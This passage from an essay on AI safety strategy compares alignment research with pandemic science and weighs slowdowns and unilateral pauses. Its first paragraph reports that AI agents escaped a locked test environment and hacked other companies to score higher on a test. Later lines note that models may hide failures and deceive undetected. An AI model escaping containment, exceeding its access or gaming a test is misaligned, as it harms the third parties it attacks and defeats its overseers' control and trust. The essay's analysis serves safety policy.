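Weaker systems will probably fail first, though, in ways that people survive. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes one such failure. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. If the causes of such failures stay the same as models become more capable, developers can find and fix them while the stakes are still low.

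Krakovna doubted this because the lessons of SARS had not carried over to COVID-19, which people could spread before they had symptoms. More capable AI systems may also differ from today's in ways that keep earlier lessons from applying. The record of failures is also incomplete, because developers learn only about the failures that a model did not hide. A model that is better at hiding them will leave a cleaner record. Wald faced a similar gap in the data on damaged bombers, but he could estimate what was missing because he knew how many aircraft had set out, whereas nobody knows how many deceptions have gone unnoticed.

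The forum post *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* looks back on the pandemic, predicts a similarly middling outcome with AI, and argues that researchers should settle for imperfect fixes. Imperfect fixes were often enough in the pandemic because doctors could correct them later. As one reader replied, the argument helps only if humanity survives the middling outcome.

Wartime scientists did face at least one question they could not settle by trial and error. Physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic explosion could set the atmosphere on fire, and they calculated that it could not. They could trust the answer because they understood the physics well. Alignment researchers do not yet have a theory of the behavior of trained models that could support a similar calculation.

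### Companies that own what researchers study

Once Chinese scientists had published the coronavirus genome, laboratories everywhere could work on it. AI companies, by contrast, own their most capable models and decide who may study them, for how long, and what those researchers may publish. Outsiders can experiment freely on models that anyone can download, but these are usually less capable than the leading companies' own models and may not show the most worrying behaviour.

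However, private ownership did not prevent reliable research in the pandemic. Pfizer and Moderna owned their vaccines and ran their own trials, but they could not sell them in the United States until the FDA had examined the results. Surgisphere also owned its data, but no regulator required it to show anyone the records before doctors and governments acted on them. AI safety research is currently closer to the Surgisphere case, because most outside researchers depend on a company's permission.

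Some proposals would change that. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated AI research. Axios' *First look* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, would go much further. He would have companies reveal "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders could check their work. Ownership would then be a much smaller obstacle, but full openness would also show competitors, and any government that wanted to catch up, how to build more capable models.

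### What is easier with software

In some ways AI safety researchers are much better placed than doctors were. The drug trial described in the introduction needed 2,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 25 to 20 percent. It needed so many because patients differ, and each could be in only one group.

A researcher can copy a model exactly and give the original and a modified version the same tasks. Suppose the change lowers the failure rate from 25 to 20 percent by fixing 7 failures in every 100 tasks and causing 2 new ones. Testing both versions on the same 280 or so tasks then gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. The experiment may take an afternoon, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat it the next day. Unlike a clinical trial, it doesn't require researchers to recruit patients, wait 28 days for outcomes or decide whether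 withholding a treatment is ethical. Retraining a large model from scratch still takes months, so this advantage is greatest for small models and for changes made after training.

But these 280 tasks involve only one model and its modified copy. Running a thousand copies of a model is more like examining one patient a thousand times than examining a thousand patients. RECOVERY's results were useful because future patients would resemble the ones in the trial. A model released next year, which researchers cannot test today, may respond quite differently to the same change.

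AI can also do much of the safety research, and pandemic scientists had no comparable help. IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers spent five to seven days on the same open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent and the people by 23 percent. The gap is large, but two people are too few to tell us much about human researchers in general.

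The problem in that experiment had a score, so the models could tell which ideas worked. Automation will probably speed up this kind of research most, while leaving a shortage of people to judge questions that have no score. It could also produce a flood of results like the one in 2020, in a field with far fewer reviewers. Mathematicians can reduce the need for reviewers by having a computer check each step of a proof, as happened when AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but no computer can yet check a claim that a model will stay honest in situations it has not encountered.

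### A deadline that people can move

Nobody could put off the arrival of the virus. Governments gained some time by slowing its spread with lockdowns, though Kulveit points out that suppressing an epidemic also makes a vaccine trial harder, because fewer volunteers catch the disease. Superintelligence, by contrast, will arrive only if people build it, and they can decide to build it more slowly.

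They have already changed the pace a little. Besides OpenAI's pause after the July breach, Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model after officials found it had similar capabilities. In the last two cases, the government restricted access to finished models, which does not necessarily slow development of the next ones.

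That month, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter about the pace of AI development. IFP later counted more than 1,300 signatures. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. By one rough count, about 4 percent of the staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, so the letter is better evidence of what some of the most senior people think than of what the average employee thinks.

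Soares thought the letter far too soft, given how many experts fear extinction. IFP objected instead that "pacing" could mean almost anything. It proposes that officials specify in advance which kinds of automated research would be too dangerous. A company that reached one of those thresholds would have a reason to move staff and computing power into safety work or new uses for existing models. Like Wald's stopping rule, this would set the limit before anyone has a result to explain away. The thresholds would be much harder to choose than Wald's, since nobody can calculate the error rates.

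The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* contains the most detailed plan for a long delay. In its scenario, which is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction, the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe the extra time as a cautious decade spent solving alignment and keeping the transition reversible. One critic objected that researchers might discover a method efficient enough to run on ordinary computers, which would make limits on large data centres useless. The plan includes measures to slow such discoveries, but the critic wanted a ban on sharing them. Kokotajlo thought a ban might have some benefits but would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

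A delay is more useful if researchers have good AI tools during it. Suppose AI help doubles the speed of alignment research every year. All the work done so far would then amount to about 17 months at today's speed, so a one-year pause in building more capable models would add about 70 percent to that total. The same pause a year ago would have added half as much work. This is a reason to pause late, although nobody knows how long it is safe to wait.

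Scott Alexander presented the plan on the blog Astral Codex Ten in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), but he still thinks a global agreement probably won't happen. In November 2026 he argued against what he calls SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), the view that careful companies should stop even if their competitors don't, and that their employees should resign. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Alexander wants people to work for an agreement but also to prepare for the race to continue. He thinks that in a race it would help if the leading companies took alignment seriously, and that less careful companies will lead if the careful ones stop.

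Some invented numbers illustrate the disagreement over whether careful companies should stop. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a global agreement, and the future goes well 90 percent of the time with an agreement and 50 percent of the time in a race that careful companies lead. The overall chance of a good future is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58 percent. If the careful companies stop and the chance of a good outcome from a race falls to 40 percent, their example has to raise the chance of an agreement from 20 to 36 percent to keep the overall chance at 58 percent. But suppose alignment is nearly hopeless in a race, with a 10 percent chance of success if the careful companies stay and 5 percent if they leave. Their example then has to raise the chance of an agreement only to about 25 percent to make up for leaving. Much of the argument therefore depends on how hard alignment would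 be in a hurry.

Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, objects in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that companies have a better option than the one Alexander attacks. He proposes that one company announce a pause, move its staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if nobody follows. The company would lose much less of its lead this way. A pause that lowered the chance of a race ending well from 50 to 48 percent would be justified if it raised the chance of an agreement from 20 to 24 percent.

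Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, is more troubled by the race itself. In the fallback plan, careful companies would get as far ahead as they can, pause just before AI becomes truly dangerous, and use their lead to make one system safe. Buterin replies that any company can believe it is the good one, and that in practice the plan is the same as trying to win. Alexander answered that he would prefer a pause by everyone or, failing that, a pause among the most safety-minded companies (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that in early December Amodei published proposals for legislation and a list of steps Anthropic had already taken on its own.

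An individual alignment researcher can't stop a training run at another company, so the deadline may be almost as far outside their control as the virus was. But when the people who run AI companies cut a safety test short because a competitor is about to release a model, they have chosen the deadline themselves, and they should count the loss of accuracy as a harm caused by that choice.
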